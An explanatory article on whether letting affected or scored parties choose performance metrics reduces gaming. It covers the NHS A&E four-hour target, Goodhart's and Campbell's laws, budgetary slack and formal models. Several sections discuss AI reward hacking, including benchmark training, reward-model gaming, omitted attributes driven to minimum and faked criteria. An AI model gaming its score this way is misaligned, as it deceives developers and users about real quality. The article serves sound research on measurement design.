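# Stakeholder participation in choosing metrics for AI systems, and gaming of those metrics

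## Measures, incentive formulas and gaming

A performance measure is a recorded quantity that stands in for something harder to observe. Hospital managers use waiting times to judge emergency care, schools use test scores to judge learning, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use scores on standard tests to judge how useful a system is. When pay, rank or further training depends on a measure, the people or systems being scored often find ways to improve their scores without improving what the measure stands for. One proposed remedy is to let the people concerned help choose both the measures and the rule that turns them into rewards.

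### The four-hour target in English emergency departments

In 2000 the Department of Health in England promised that by December 2004 nobody would spend more than four hours in an accident and emergency (A&E) department. This time was measured from a patient's arrival until admission, transfer or discharge. Patients had named shorter A&E waits as the improvement they most wanted, according to *Improving Emergency Care in England* (2004), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending. From 2001 the government gave each National Health Service (NHS) trust, a body that runs hospitals or an ambulance service, a public rating of zero to three stars. A trust that missed a few key targets risked a zero rating, and its chief executive risked dismissal, according to Bevan and Hood's *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006).

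The share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, and the National Audit Office found evidence that patients were more satisfied.

Some patients, however, were now waiting outside the hospital. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, then the health service's watchdog, found patients kept in queues of ambulances until the hospital was confident of dealing with them within four hours. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, note that an ambulance in such a queue cannot answer another call, and refer to one fatal case. According to Hospital Healthcare Europe's *Claims of “patient stacking” in UK ambulances*, the trade union Unison made the same accusation, and the *Observer* newspaper reported stays of up to five hours in ambulances and at least 44,000 delays in 15 months. The count of delays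 does not distinguish hospitals that were protecting their figures from those that had run out of space.

By 2019 the official rules limited the practice. Under NHS England's *A&E Attendances and Emergency Admissions Monthly Return Definitions* (2019), the clock starts when the ambulance crew hands the patient over or 15 minutes after the ambulance arrives, whichever is earlier.

### Goal, measure and formula

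The goal in this case was prompt and good emergency care. The measure (or metric) was the recorded time between a patient's arrival and departure. The incentive formula turned those times into consequences through a four-hour cut-off, the share of patients who had to fall below it, and the resulting star rating.

Choosing what to measure and choosing the formula that scores it are separate decisions, and the difference matters for who gets a say. Suppose an emergency department treats 100 patients and needs 98 of them out within four hours. Moving one patient on at 3 hours 55 minutes instead of 4 hours 5 minutes can decide whether the department passes, while moving another on at five hours instead of eleven has no effect on the result. If the formula used the average wait, those six hours would count 36 times as much as the ten minutes, even though the measure would still be each patient's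 waiting time. The King's Fund, a health think tank, linked the pass/fail rule to a spike in hospital admissions just before the four-hour mark, and reported NHS England's hope that using an average would even out the spike.

The required percentage has also changed, though the measure has stayed the same. It was 90% of patients from March 2003 and 98% from January 2005. The government and NHS England asked for 78% in March 2026, according to The Independent's *What the latest NHS hospital figures for England show* (2026), and hospitals reached 77.1%, according to NHS England's *March was busiest month ever for A&Es amid meningitis outbreak* (2026).

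An incentive formula does not have to include a pass mark or money. Custers, Hurley and colleagues (2008), in *Selecting effective incentive structures in health care*, reviewed 85 articles and documents and found schemes that used bonuses, withheld payments, performance-based fees, public reporting, extra autonomy and the replacement of managers. Withholding a payment may motivate a hospital more than offering a bonus on the same measure, because the hospital loses income it had counted on and people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The evidence comparing the two was very limited.

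Gaming means raising a measure in ways that do not serve the goal, as when a manager holds a patient in an ambulance knowing that this helps nobody. Surrogation, a term from accounting research, means coming to treat the measure as if it were the goal. A manager who believes that a 98% score *is* good emergency care has surrogated, and may never feel that anything is wrong.

Outsiders struggle to tell gaming from success. Bevan and Hood point out that when a trust reports meeting its target, neither government nor the public can distinguish four situations: care is good throughout; care is good where it is measured but unacceptably poor elsewhere; staff have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose; or the trust missed the target and concealed this in its records. Patient surveys hinted that the A&E figures overstated hospitals' performance. Bevan and Hood note that officially 96%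 of patients were within the four-hour limit in 2004/05, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported this. Patients may misjudge time, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 19-point gap.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two sayings from the 1970s describe the general problem. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote one of them in a paper on British monetary policy for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, which the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies as the first reference to Goodhart's law. Central banks had begun to target the quantity of money, each choosing the definition of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns tended to involve the measure a central bank had targeted. Goodhart's law states that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure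 on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account posted on a central-banking blog without a source, Goodhart recalls the sentence as a throwaway line based on limited observation. The best-known version came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, wrote that the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the stronger the pressure to falsify it becomes, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to track. This is known as Campbell's law. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana, in the United States, that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on that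 test.

Under Goodhart's law, the four-hour A&E figure becomes a worse guide to the quality of care once it is used as a target. Campbell's law adds that the target tends to damage care itself, for example when an ambulance is stuck outside a hospital while someone else needs it. Neither law covers who chooses the measure. Both describe tendencies, so a target can still do some good, and the A&E target led to gaming but probably also to a real fall in waiting.

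### Four kinds of gaming

Gaming takes several forms, and they call for different defences.

- Shifting effort towards what the formula counts. Eye services in Bristol met a target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, and at least 25 patients were estimated to have lost their vision over two years.
- Selecting cases that will score well. By anecdotal accounts, some surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients once death rates were public.
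- Selecting measures, or thresholds, that are easy to meet. Soviet factory managers took care not to beat the plan by much, because planners based next year's target on this year's output.
- Misreporting. A third of ambulance trusts altered their response times, which raised recorded performance by between 2% and 6%, according to Public Finance's *Ambulance trusts fudge response data* (2003).

The ambulance queues fall in the same category as the Bristol eye services, because staff moved the wait to a stage where it wasn't measured. The boundaries between the categories are not sharp, and false records are not always deliberate. The inspectors who found the altered response times partly blamed loose guidelines and a poor understanding of software.

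In the studies that Bevan and Hood collected, between 7% and 33% of the organisations examined had gamed their figures. They stress that nobody audited the data systematically and that much of the evidence was found by chance, so these percentages are a rough guide at best.

### Who takes part, and with how much power

Three groups have a stake in a measure. Scored parties are the people, organisations or AI systems whose performance is measured, such as the hospital trusts in this case. Affected parties, such as patients, live with the results. The third group pays for the work or builds the system, and usually sets the terms. It includes health departments, insurers and AI developers. One body can belong to two groups. Ambulance trusts were scored on their own target of reaching 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and were also adversely affected when hospitals kept their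 vehicles queuing.

How much power participants have varies even more than who they are. At the weak end, officials consult them. For NHS England's *Clinically led review of urgent and emergency care standards* (2021), officials asked the public and NHS staff about proposed new A&E measures, but not about the level of performance hospitals should reach, a part of the formula that the government kept for itself to decide.

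Participants may instead rate outputs, for example by scoring a hospital visit or picking the better of two chatbot answers. Their judgements count directly towards the result, but somebody else decides what to ask and how to add up the replies.

Choosing criteria goes further, because it decides what counts at all. The A&E clock stops when a patient enters a ward, so whoever defines "ward" controls part of the measure, even though the definition can look like a technicality. Some hospitals had met a separate 12-hour target by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. The NHS England definitions rule that out and list what patients should find in a ward, including privacy, washing facilities and hot meals. Local managers who are unsure whether a space qualifies should seek outside advice and involve patients' representatives.

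Setting weights means deciding how much each criterion counts and where the thresholds lie, and payers tend to keep this power. Custers and colleagues list no patients at either of the meetings they held to work out which incentive models suited the Canadian province of Ontario. The first meeting brought together ten ministry policymakers, four researchers and three health service providers, and the second consisted of 13 senior policymakers.

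A veto, finally, lets a group block a measure or formula that it considers harmful, even if it wrote none of it.

A measure is participatory if the parties it scores or affects had real power to choose or change it. It is imposed if a funder, regulator, manager or developer set it without giving others that power. The four-hour target was imposed because, although it responded to a problem patients had raised, the department chose how to measure the time, the cut-off and the penalties.

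### How an AI system gets its score

AI developers face the same choices in three main settings.

The simplest is evaluation on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. An evaluator runs the system on every task, marks the results and reports a figure such as the percentage correct. Even if the system learns nothing from this, its developer does and can adjust the next version to score higher, so in practice a benchmark measures the developer too. A developer that trains a system on the benchmark's questions does what the Texarkana contractors did.

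Training on human preferences makes the score part of the learning process. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a number. In the standard version, if answers A and B have the numbers *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*))). Equal numbers mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for A means about 73%. The developer then adjusts the original system so that its answers get higher numbers. (Some methods skip the reward model and learn from the choices directly.) Disagreement among raters is largely lost in this process. If 60 out of 100 prefer A, A still gets the higher number, only by a smaller margin than if more raters had preferred it.

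Training on rubrics replaces the overall verdict on an answer with a rubric, which is a weighted set of grading criteria. An answer to a parent's question about a child's fever might earn points for asking the child's age and for listing the signs that call for urgent care, and lose points for giving a wrong dose of medicine. An AI model, called the judge model, checks whether the answer meets each criterion. A program combines the results into a score, and training pushes the system towards answers that score higher.

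| Setting | Choices of measure | Choices of formula |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Which tasks to include; what counts as a correct answer | How to combine tasks; how many attempts to allow; what score permits release |
| Preference training | Which requests and raters to use; what instructions to give the raters | How to merge conflicting choices; how hard to push towards a high reward |
| Rubric training | Which criteria to list; which judge model to use | The weight of each criterion; deductions; any minimum score |

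In both kinds of training, the AI system is the scored party, the developer sets the terms, and users are the affected parties. Gaming by a system in training is called reward hacking, which means the reward rises while the intended quality does not. The system need not plan to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. This differs from the case of the hospital manager, who might respond to an invitation to help choose the target out of a sense of fairness or professional pride.

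### The question and three answers to it

People disagree about whether gaming becomes less common when scored or affected parties have real power over the measures and the incentive formula. Some argue that it does, because people who helped choose a measure understand its purpose and have less reason to cheat. Critics reply that the same power lets people choose the measures they can most easily raise. Others hold that gaming depends on what the score leaves out, whoever designed it, so participation helps only when it adds what was missing.

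## The case for and against letting people choose their own measures

Supporters and critics of letting people choose their own measures both accept that doctors, teachers, patients and users know things about a measure that the people paying for the work do not. Supporters expect these groups to use that knowledge to improve the measure. Critics expect at least some of their members to use it for their own benefit, and to find that easier with a measure they chose than with one imposed on them.

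### What participants know

Much skilled work is so specific to its setting that outsiders struggle to measure it well. Groen, Wilderom and Wouters (2017) argue this in *High Job Performance Through Co-Developing Performance Measures With Employees* about people who deliver a product or service themselves, such as factory operators, builders, doctors and professors. These employees know which parts of the job matter and which numbers their own effort affects. The researchers define participation as influence over what the organisation measures, how it calculates the result, what target it sets and how it later changes any of these, which is much more than consultation.

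People who live with a system's results know things its developers may not. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe a model that predicted strokes from medical records. Some of its best predictors, such as accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, made no sense as risk factors. The records showed who had been diagnosed with a stroke, which depends on seeing a doctor and getting the right tests, so the model had largely learned to pick out people who use health care a lot. A patient who puts off appointments because of the cost might have spotted the problem early. Thomas and Uminsky want the people most affected by a system to help develop its metrics from the start. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) proposes that developers of speech systems pair every overall score with at least one evaluation in which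 affected communities decide what counts as evidence and how to interpret the outcome.

None of this helps if participants can only choose from a list that experts wrote. According to *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), most research on involving people in fairness metrics limits them to judging individual decisions, comparing models or picking a ready-made metric. One proposed tool lets people write their own formulas, but it appears difficult to use without AI expertise. Somebody usually has to turn a complaint into a number, and that person gains a good deal of power over the measure.

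Participants may also know the loopholes. Groen and colleagues argue that a measure that includes many details from the workplace leaves less room for gaming later. Before the four-hour A&E target took effect, an ambulance crew could have warned officials about queues outside hospitals, and a nurse could have warned them that trolleys would be counted as beds. But participants who know about a loophole may not want to close it. Ambulance crews had every reason to speak up because they lost time in the queues, while a hospital chief executive worried about the star rating had a reason to keep quiet.

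### Why taking part might change people's motives

Supporters answer that people who help choose a measure accept its purpose and lose interest in gaming it. Groen and colleagues base this on social exchange theory, which holds that people tend to return fair treatment. By this reasoning, giving staff a say is fair treatment, so few of them will abuse the opportunity, either while designing the measure or in their work afterwards.

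Some evidence supports the first step. Van Veen-Dirks, Leliveld and Kaufmann (2021), in *The effect of enabling versus coercive performance measurement systems on procedural fairness*, asked students and an online sample to read about a fictitious measurement system at a business school. Participants who read that the school had involved its employees in developing the system generally thought the procedure fairer than those who read that it had not. However, they were judging a fictitious case and had no scores of their own at stake.

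Business of Government's *Can performance measures create undesired behaviors?* (2019) summarises Michael Harris and Bill Tayler's advice to managers on surrogation, the habit of treating the measure as the goal. They recommend having the people who will carry out a strategy help formulate it. In their example, doctors who help design a hospital's objectives understand them better, and can then choose the right course of action even when a metric favours a different one.

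Harris and Tayler also discuss Wells Fargo, the American bank where staff under pressure to sell more products to each customer opened 3.5 million accounts without consent. Giving staff a say in the strategy might not have prevented this, because an employee who opens a secret account presumably knows that it doesn't help the customer. This is gaming rather than surrogation, so a clearer understanding of the goal would do little to stop it.

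An earlier study that Tayler co-wrote, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), found that managers who selected a strategy were less prone to surrogation. Deliberating about the strategy made no detectable difference, which surprised the researchers. If the same holds for measures, asking people for their views will do little to reduce surrogation unless they also get to decide. But people who choose a measure rather than a strategy might become more attached to it.

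Groen and colleagues give the most detailed account of how co-development might work. They use the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, which holds that whether a person does something depends on their beliefs about whether it is worth doing (attitude), whether people who matter to them expect it and do it themselves (perceived norms), and whether they are capable of it (perceived control).

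Suppose a repair technician's employer counts the jobs she closes each day, and she and her colleagues persuade the employer to count repairs that last a month instead. The new measure is more sensitive to her skill and more precise about what matters, and she can check it against her own records. Groen and colleagues call the combination of these qualities, as employees see them, perceived measurement quality. They expected it to strengthen all three beliefs, so the technician would see more point in doing well, know that her colleagues expect it, and have a better idea of how to do it.

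The researchers then surveyed 88 pairs of employees and managers. Employees who felt they had more influence over their measures thought the measures were better. Those who thought their measures were better felt more capable of doing their jobs well, and those who felt more capable received higher ratings from their managers. Neither attitude nor norms were reliably linked to the ratings.

Even the route through perceived control was weak. Its three links had standardised coefficients of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.30, which multiply to about 0.05, so an employee one standard deviation higher on influence would be about 0.05 standard deviations higher on performance. The simple correlation between influence and performance was only 0.02.

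The result for attitude does not support the ownership argument. The correlation between having influence and valuing good performance was −0.01, although nearly everyone reported a good attitude (about 5.8 on a seven-point scale), which left little room for a difference to appear. If anything, the survey suggests that co-developed measures help people by making it clear how to do well, and it gives little sign that they make people value good performance more. The survey did not measure gaming.

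### Asking for an easy target

The best-known objection is that people who propose their own targets may set them too low. Suppose a worker can make 100 units a week. Her manager doesn't know this, so he asks her to propose a target and promises £50 for every week she reaches it. She proposes 80. With a target of 100, a broken machine or a day's illness would cost her the bonus, but with a target of 80 she is almost certain to get it and can work less hard. Accountants call the 20-unit gap budgetary slack.

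Her production records would pass an audit, but the manager is paying extra for ordinary work. The sales team, planning for 80 units, may also turn away an order that the factory could have filled. If the manager starts to assume that everyone understates and adds a quarter to each proposal, the worker who said 80 gets a target of 100, and an honest colleague who said 100 gets an impossible 125. Next year the colleague will probably say 80 too.

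Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, argues that in almost every company that pays managers for meeting a budget or target, managers understate what they can do, their superiors overstate it, and the company loses the information it needs to coordinate its work. In one company he describes, division heads submitted forecasts low enough that they would likely meet them but not so low that they would infuriate the chief executive, and every year the better negotiators got the easier targets.

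One division of the same company spent five years citing an expensive security project as a reason to lower its target. Senior managers refused each time, and the division never started the project. In 1998 the division lost $30 million to fraud, about half of which the project could have prevented. Jensen gives many such examples, though he admits that the evidence on the overall cost is not extensive.

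He thinks companies can keep budgets if they change the pay formula. If the manager pays £2 for every unit, 100 units earn the worker £200 whether she proposed 80 or 100, so she gains nothing by understating. The payment has to start from the first unit, not from the target. In an experiment with 166 students, Presslee (2013), in *The Effects of Reward Type and Relative Performance Information on Budget Slack*, offered a reward worth $1 for each order completed above a target the student chose, so lowering the target by one order was worth $1.

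Jensen goes too far when he says that purely linear pay gives people no incentive to game the system. A worker paid £2 a unit has no reason to lie about her target, but she may still rush the work or make whichever units are quickest. Linear pay therefore solves the problem of choosing targets but not the problem of choosing measures.

People don't always take as much slack as they can get. Presslee cites research suggesting that they value being honest, and cheat only as far as they can justify it to themselves. In his experiment, students who learned how far others had beaten their own targets set easier ones, because they took the figures as a sign that this was acceptable. Groen and colleagues hoped that perceived norms would encourage good work, but such norms can evidently encourage slack too. Presslee also notes that some slack is useful where conditions are uncertain. A worker whose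 machine often breaks down, for example, may be right to propose 80.

Whether the measures affect pay seems to matter a good deal. *Employee participation in developing performance measures and job performance* (2013), a survey of 86 pairs of employees and managers, found that participation had a positive indirect link with performance where managers used the measures to evaluate people, and a negative one where they used them to set financial rewards. Harris and Tayler, who favour participation, also advise managers to loosen the link between metrics and pay, so their view of bonuses for hitting a target is close to Jensen's.

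### Choosing a flattering measure

A person can also gain, without lying about what they can achieve, by choosing a measure on which they already do well. Suppose pupils at one school average 80 points in reading and 60 in maths, while pupils at another average 60 in reading and 80 in maths. If the government judges both schools on reading, the average score is 70. If each school may choose its subject, both report 80. The average has risen by ten points although no pupil has learned anything more, and both head teachers may sincerely believe they chose the more important subject.

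Supporters cannot easily dismiss this, because their own theory suggests the same thing. Groen and colleagues say that employees want measures to capture their productive actions, or at least the favourable ones, so that their superiors will recognise their efforts. An employee who proposes a measure that reflects only favourable actions will think it is excellent.

The same thing can happen with the weights given to measures. In *Are Incentive Contracts Rigged by Powerful CEOs?*, Morse, Nanda and Seru (2010) studied American firms from 1992 to 2003 and concluded that powerful chief executives get their boards to put more weight on whichever performance measures turned out better. By their estimate, this rigging accounts for 10% to 30% of the sensitivity of incentive pay to performance, and firms where it occurs tend to do worse afterwards.

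Wan objects in *Incentive Contracts are not Rigged by Powerful CEOs* that almost all firms change their incentive contracts after the fact, whether or not their chief executive is powerful, and that a sensible board might do so too. Morse, Nanda and Seru reply in *Compensation Rigging by Powerful CEOs* that sensible revisions would not explain the loss in firm value that follows. Their reply has some force, but a firm in trouble might both rewrite its contracts and lose value, so the later decline does not settle whether the revisions were sensible.

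Chief executives have unusual power over the people who set their pay, which an ordinary nurse or teacher acting alone does not have. But letting people choose freely from a menu of measures gives everyone a little of that power. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, has offered doctors such a menu, and AI developers have a similar freedom when they decide which benchmark results to publish.

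### Who controls the process

Critics also worry that a participatory process will serve whoever is best organised. A professional association can pay someone to attend every meeting about a measure that affects its members' income. Patients may have more at stake in total, but each has only a small share of it, most have never met, and few can take a day off work to discuss definitions. The resulting measure may favour the association even though it has the authority of a public process.

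Shareholders face this difficulty even though they own the firm. Morse and colleagues suggest that shareholders may put up with chief executives who rig their own pay partly because rigging is hard to detect and a campaign to replace the board is expensive.

In AI development, the organisation running the participation process may itself capture it. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems. Of these, 58% had involved typical end-users. Although 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, only 11% had involved such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but 4% had involved the public. Respondents most often said that the development team, senior executives and company lawyers decided how far to involve others. One interviewee described pressure to "try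 and get the answers that we want".

Most of the respondents came from an online panel, and the questions covered AI development in general, so the figures provide little direct evidence about metrics. They do suggest that developers often leave out the people whose knowledge is least familiar to them. Developers can correct this by inviting more people. An outside group taking over the process is a separate problem that needs a different remedy, and inviting more people might make it worse if the new places go to whoever is best prepared to fill them.

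### Scored parties and affected parties

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are thinking of different people. Thomas and Uminsky mostly have in mind the people on whom an AI system is used. Jensen writes about managers with a bonus at stake, and Morse and colleagues about chief executives. A patient who helps to choose a measure for A&E gets no bonus from an easy target, so the argument about slack hardly applies to her. The ownership argument doesn't apply either, because however attached she becomes to the measure, the hospital manager decides whether to keep an ambulance waiting.

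The case for letting affected parties choose measures rests mainly on what they know. They can say what a measure leaves out and, unlike the manager, they usually have no reason to hide a loophole that harms them. They are less likely to know about tricks they can't see, such as changing a time in a computer record.

The parties being scored know more than others about how to game a metric, and they have more to gain from it. The case for giving them power over the choice of metrics therefore depends heavily on whether a sense of ownership changes their motives. Groen and colleagues and Harris and Tayler deserve credit for making their arguments about these parties, since critics worry about them most.

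People affected by a system may also benefit from distorted measurements of it. Parents are affected by a school's teaching, but if a good ranking raises the value of their homes, they may prefer a flattering measure to an accurate one. People who compare chatbot answers may exaggerate their preferences if they think this will shift the result.

Many people want to involve affected parties for reasons other than preventing gaming. Kallina and colleagues analysed 56 guidance documents on responsible AI from 29 organisations and identified five expected benefits of involving stakeholders: a fairer balance of power, a better understanding of the setting, earlier warning of risks, more public understanding and trust, and closer public scrutiny. Reducing gaming is not among the five, though scrutiny might help with it. Evidence that participation fails to reduce gaming would therefore not undermine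 most of these reasons for involving stakeholders.

### What each side predicts

Both sides expect scores to rise when people choose their own measures, so higher scores don't show which side is right. A fair test needs a separate check on the goal, such as the patient surveys that cast doubt on the official A&E figures. Supporters have a good case if the separate check improves about as much as the scores, and critics have a good case if it doesn't improve at all. Researchers have looked for this kind of evidence in a trial of school scorecards in Uganda and in an experiment that gave people a chance to misreport their results.

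| Factual question | Supporters expect | Critics expect |
|---|---|---|
| With the same pay and the same chance of getting caught, do people misreport less on a measure they helped to choose? | Yes, because they accept its purpose | No, because cheating still pays just as well |
| How do the targets that people propose compare with what they can do? | They are close, because people return fair treatment | They are too low, and the gap grows with the bonus |
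| Which measures do scored parties choose from a menu? | Those that best reflect the work | Those on which they already score well |
| Do affected parties add criteria that experts missed? | Yes, and the additions expose failures that the old measure hid | Sometimes, but the final list favours organised groups |
| Does the power to decide reduce gaming more than consultation does? | Yes, because people feel responsible for a measure they chose | No, because scored parties gain more room to help themselves |

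## The view that gaming depends on what the score leaves out

Supporters and critics of participation mostly disagree about how people behave once they have a say. A third view puts less weight on who has a say and holds that gaming comes from a gap between the score and the goal, combined with pressure to raise the score. A hospital chief executive who may lose their job over the four-hour target has the same reason to keep ambulances queuing whether the government or the hospital's own staff chose the target. On this view, participation helps only if it narrows the gap or eases the pressure.

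The view rests mainly on mathematical models from economics and AI research. These models leave out a great deal, but researchers can use them to work out when an extra criterion helps or does harm.

### How rewards direct attention

Economists had trouble explaining why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could pay for results. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) proposed that employers do this because most jobs involve several tasks, only some of which can be measured. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and to drill pupils in the basic skills that the tests covered.

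In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees only measures of that effort, which contain some error, and pays a fixed sum plus a set rate for each point on each measure. The worker adds effort to a task until the extra pay no longer makes up for the burden of the extra work. When all the tasks draw on the same time and attention, a worker who is offered a higher rate for one task puts less effort into the others.

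Suppose a school can measure basic skills but not thinking skills. If the measure of basic skills has no error, the best rate of pay for them is

B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, B₂ is the value of the same effort on thinking skills, and k is how much effort on thinking skills the teacher gives up for each extra unit on basic skills. If B₁ is £10, B₂ is £8 and k is one half, the best rate is £6, not £10. If B₂ is £12 and k is 1, the formula gives minus £2, and the school should pay no bonus at all. Errors in the measure reduce the best rate further, because they make the teacher's income less certain. But k can also be negative. If preparing lessons on basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking skills, the school should pay a higher rate.

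Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest case is a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail, and the job is worthless without it. The best contract then pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would draw all the builder's attention to speed. This result assumes that people enjoy working up to a point, since otherwise the builder would do nothing under a fixed price.

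Most of the remedies that follow from this model weaken the incentive to favor measured tasks over unmeasured ones. An employer can pay less for the measured tasks, or assign the two kinds of task to different people, although a factory worker can't easily make a product and leave its quality to a colleague. Asking workers or customers what the measures miss would instead narrow the gap between the measures and the employer's goals.

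### Twelve units of effort

A small example shows how much a missing criterion can reduce the value of a piece of work. A writer, who could be a person or an AI system, has 12 units of effort to spend on a leaflet for patients. The patients want it complete, correct and brief. If the writer spends *c* units on completeness, *a* on correctness and *b* on brevity, the true value of the leaflet is √*c* + √*a* + √*b*. Because of the square roots, each further unit spent on the same quality adds less than the one before, so the best split is four units on each, for a value of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

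The writer, however, cares only about the score, which may give the qualities different weights. If a quality has weight *w* and the writer has already spent *x* units of effort on it, a little more effort raises the score at a rate of *w*/(2√*x*). The writer gains by moving effort to any quality with a higher rate, so the rates are equal when the score is as high as possible. √*x* is then proportional to *w*, so effort is proportional to the square of the weight, and a quality with twice the weight gets four times the effort.

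| What the score counts | Effort on completeness, correctness, brevity | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness only | 12, 0, 0 | 3.46 |
| Completeness and correctness | 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 |
| All three, with equal weights | 4, 4, 4 | 6.00 |
| All three, with double weight on completeness | 8, 2, 2 | 5.66 |

Leaving out brevity causes a loss of 1.10, while doubling the weight on completeness causes a loss of only 0.34. The weight on completeness would have to be four times the others to cause as large a loss as leaving out brevity. In this example, a patient who notices that brevity isn't scored helps more than a committee that corrects a moderately wrong weight.

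If the weights are very wrong, however, with completeness counting 100 times as much as the other two, the value falls to 3.53, which is almost as bad as scoring completeness alone. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind about outcomes where one quality can improve only at the expense of another. However bad people find such an outcome, some score that rewards every quality they care about will lead a powerful enough system to it. In the paper's example, an AI system runs a restaurant, and its score rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. The system may still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely. The proof shows that such scores exist, but not how likely a developer is to choose one.

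A score can also go wrong even when it includes the right criteria and weights them correctly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes wrong weights from measuring a quality in the wrong terms and from measuring it over too narrow a range. The A&E target covered too narrow a range because it ignored waits in ambulances.

### How far an omission can go

In the leaflet example, a quality that the score ignores falls to zero and stops there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how bad the outcome can get in general. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in an AI system's objective. More of each attribute is always better, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum level. The system maximizes its objective.

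If the system settles into a final state, every attribute that the objective omits will be at its lowest level. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above that level. The system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. This would improve its result, so it would not yet have reached the best state for its objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, the system pushes those two to about 7.07 each and the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation,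 the total rises at first and then falls, so good early results are weak evidence that an objective is safe.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition rules out cases in which ever larger gains in revenue make up for ever larger losses in well-being. It tends to hold when each further gain is worth less than the last or requires giving up more. But many real attributes can't fall without limit, and few people pursue a bonus as thoroughly as the theorem assumes, so it applies better to very powerful AI systems than to hospital managers.

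Strong pressure on an imperfect score does not always do harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) treat a score as the goal plus an error, and examine how the goal changes as one selects only cases with higher and higher scores. If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more, the goal keeps improving. With variances of 4 and 1 and no link between the two, it gains about 0.8 points for each extra point of score. But if the error is occasionally enormous, the highest scores come mostly from errors. In one such case, where large errors also tend to go with poor results, the goal falls towards its minimum. A measure that is always slightly off may therefore be safer than one that is usually right but occasionally far too high.

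Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing the attributes its objective omits, which is hard when nobody has a list of them. The other is to revise the objective regularly, so that it always covers the attributes people would currently gain most from improving. They prove that regular revision leads to steady improvement if the system wastes nothing and changes the world little between revisions.

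The proof gives participants a reason to keep meeting. Patients who meet only once may not mention a quality that is fine at the time, and that quality may be the next to suffer. However, in the model only one person makes the revisions, and that person knows exactly what they want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining different people's preferences for later work.

### Criteria that people can fake

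Adding a criterion always helped in the table above because the writer could raise the brevity score only by making the leaflet shorter. Suppose instead that the score uses a word count, and that the writer can move text into an attachment that the count ignores. One unit of effort spent on this trick improves the count as much as three units of careful cutting. If the writer spends *f* units on the trick, the brevity part of the score is √(*b* + 3*f*).

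The writer now puts no effort into real brevity. Since √(3*f*) equals √3 × √*f*, faking works like a quality with a weight of √3. Effort splits in proportion to the squares of the weights, 1:1:3, so 2.4 units go to completeness, 2.4 to correctness and 7.2 to faking. The score rises from 6 to 7.75, but the true value falls to √2.4 + √2.4 = 3.10. The true value was 4.90 when the score left out brevity, so patients would have been better off if nobody had raised it.

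A smaller weight doesn't solve the problem. At half the weight, the true value is 4.18, still below 4.90, and no weight, however small, makes the writer cut any sentences. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, prove this for a much wider range of cases. If other activities can raise every measure as much as real work does, with less effort, no scoring rule that rewards higher measures will get people to do the real work.

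They also show that combining measures can prevent gaming even when each measure could be gamed alone. A student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test and the homework, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test alone and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. If only the test counts, the student cheats. If both count equally, an hour of studying is worth 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying only 3, so the student studies. When points rise in direct proportion to effort, the student will study as long as the test makes up between one third and two thirds of the grade.

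The leaflet is a harder case because brevity is so easy to fake. Faking it would take as much effort as actually making the leaflet brief only if there were at least three measures of brevity, each needing its own trick. One of them might be how long a patient takes to find the right dose.

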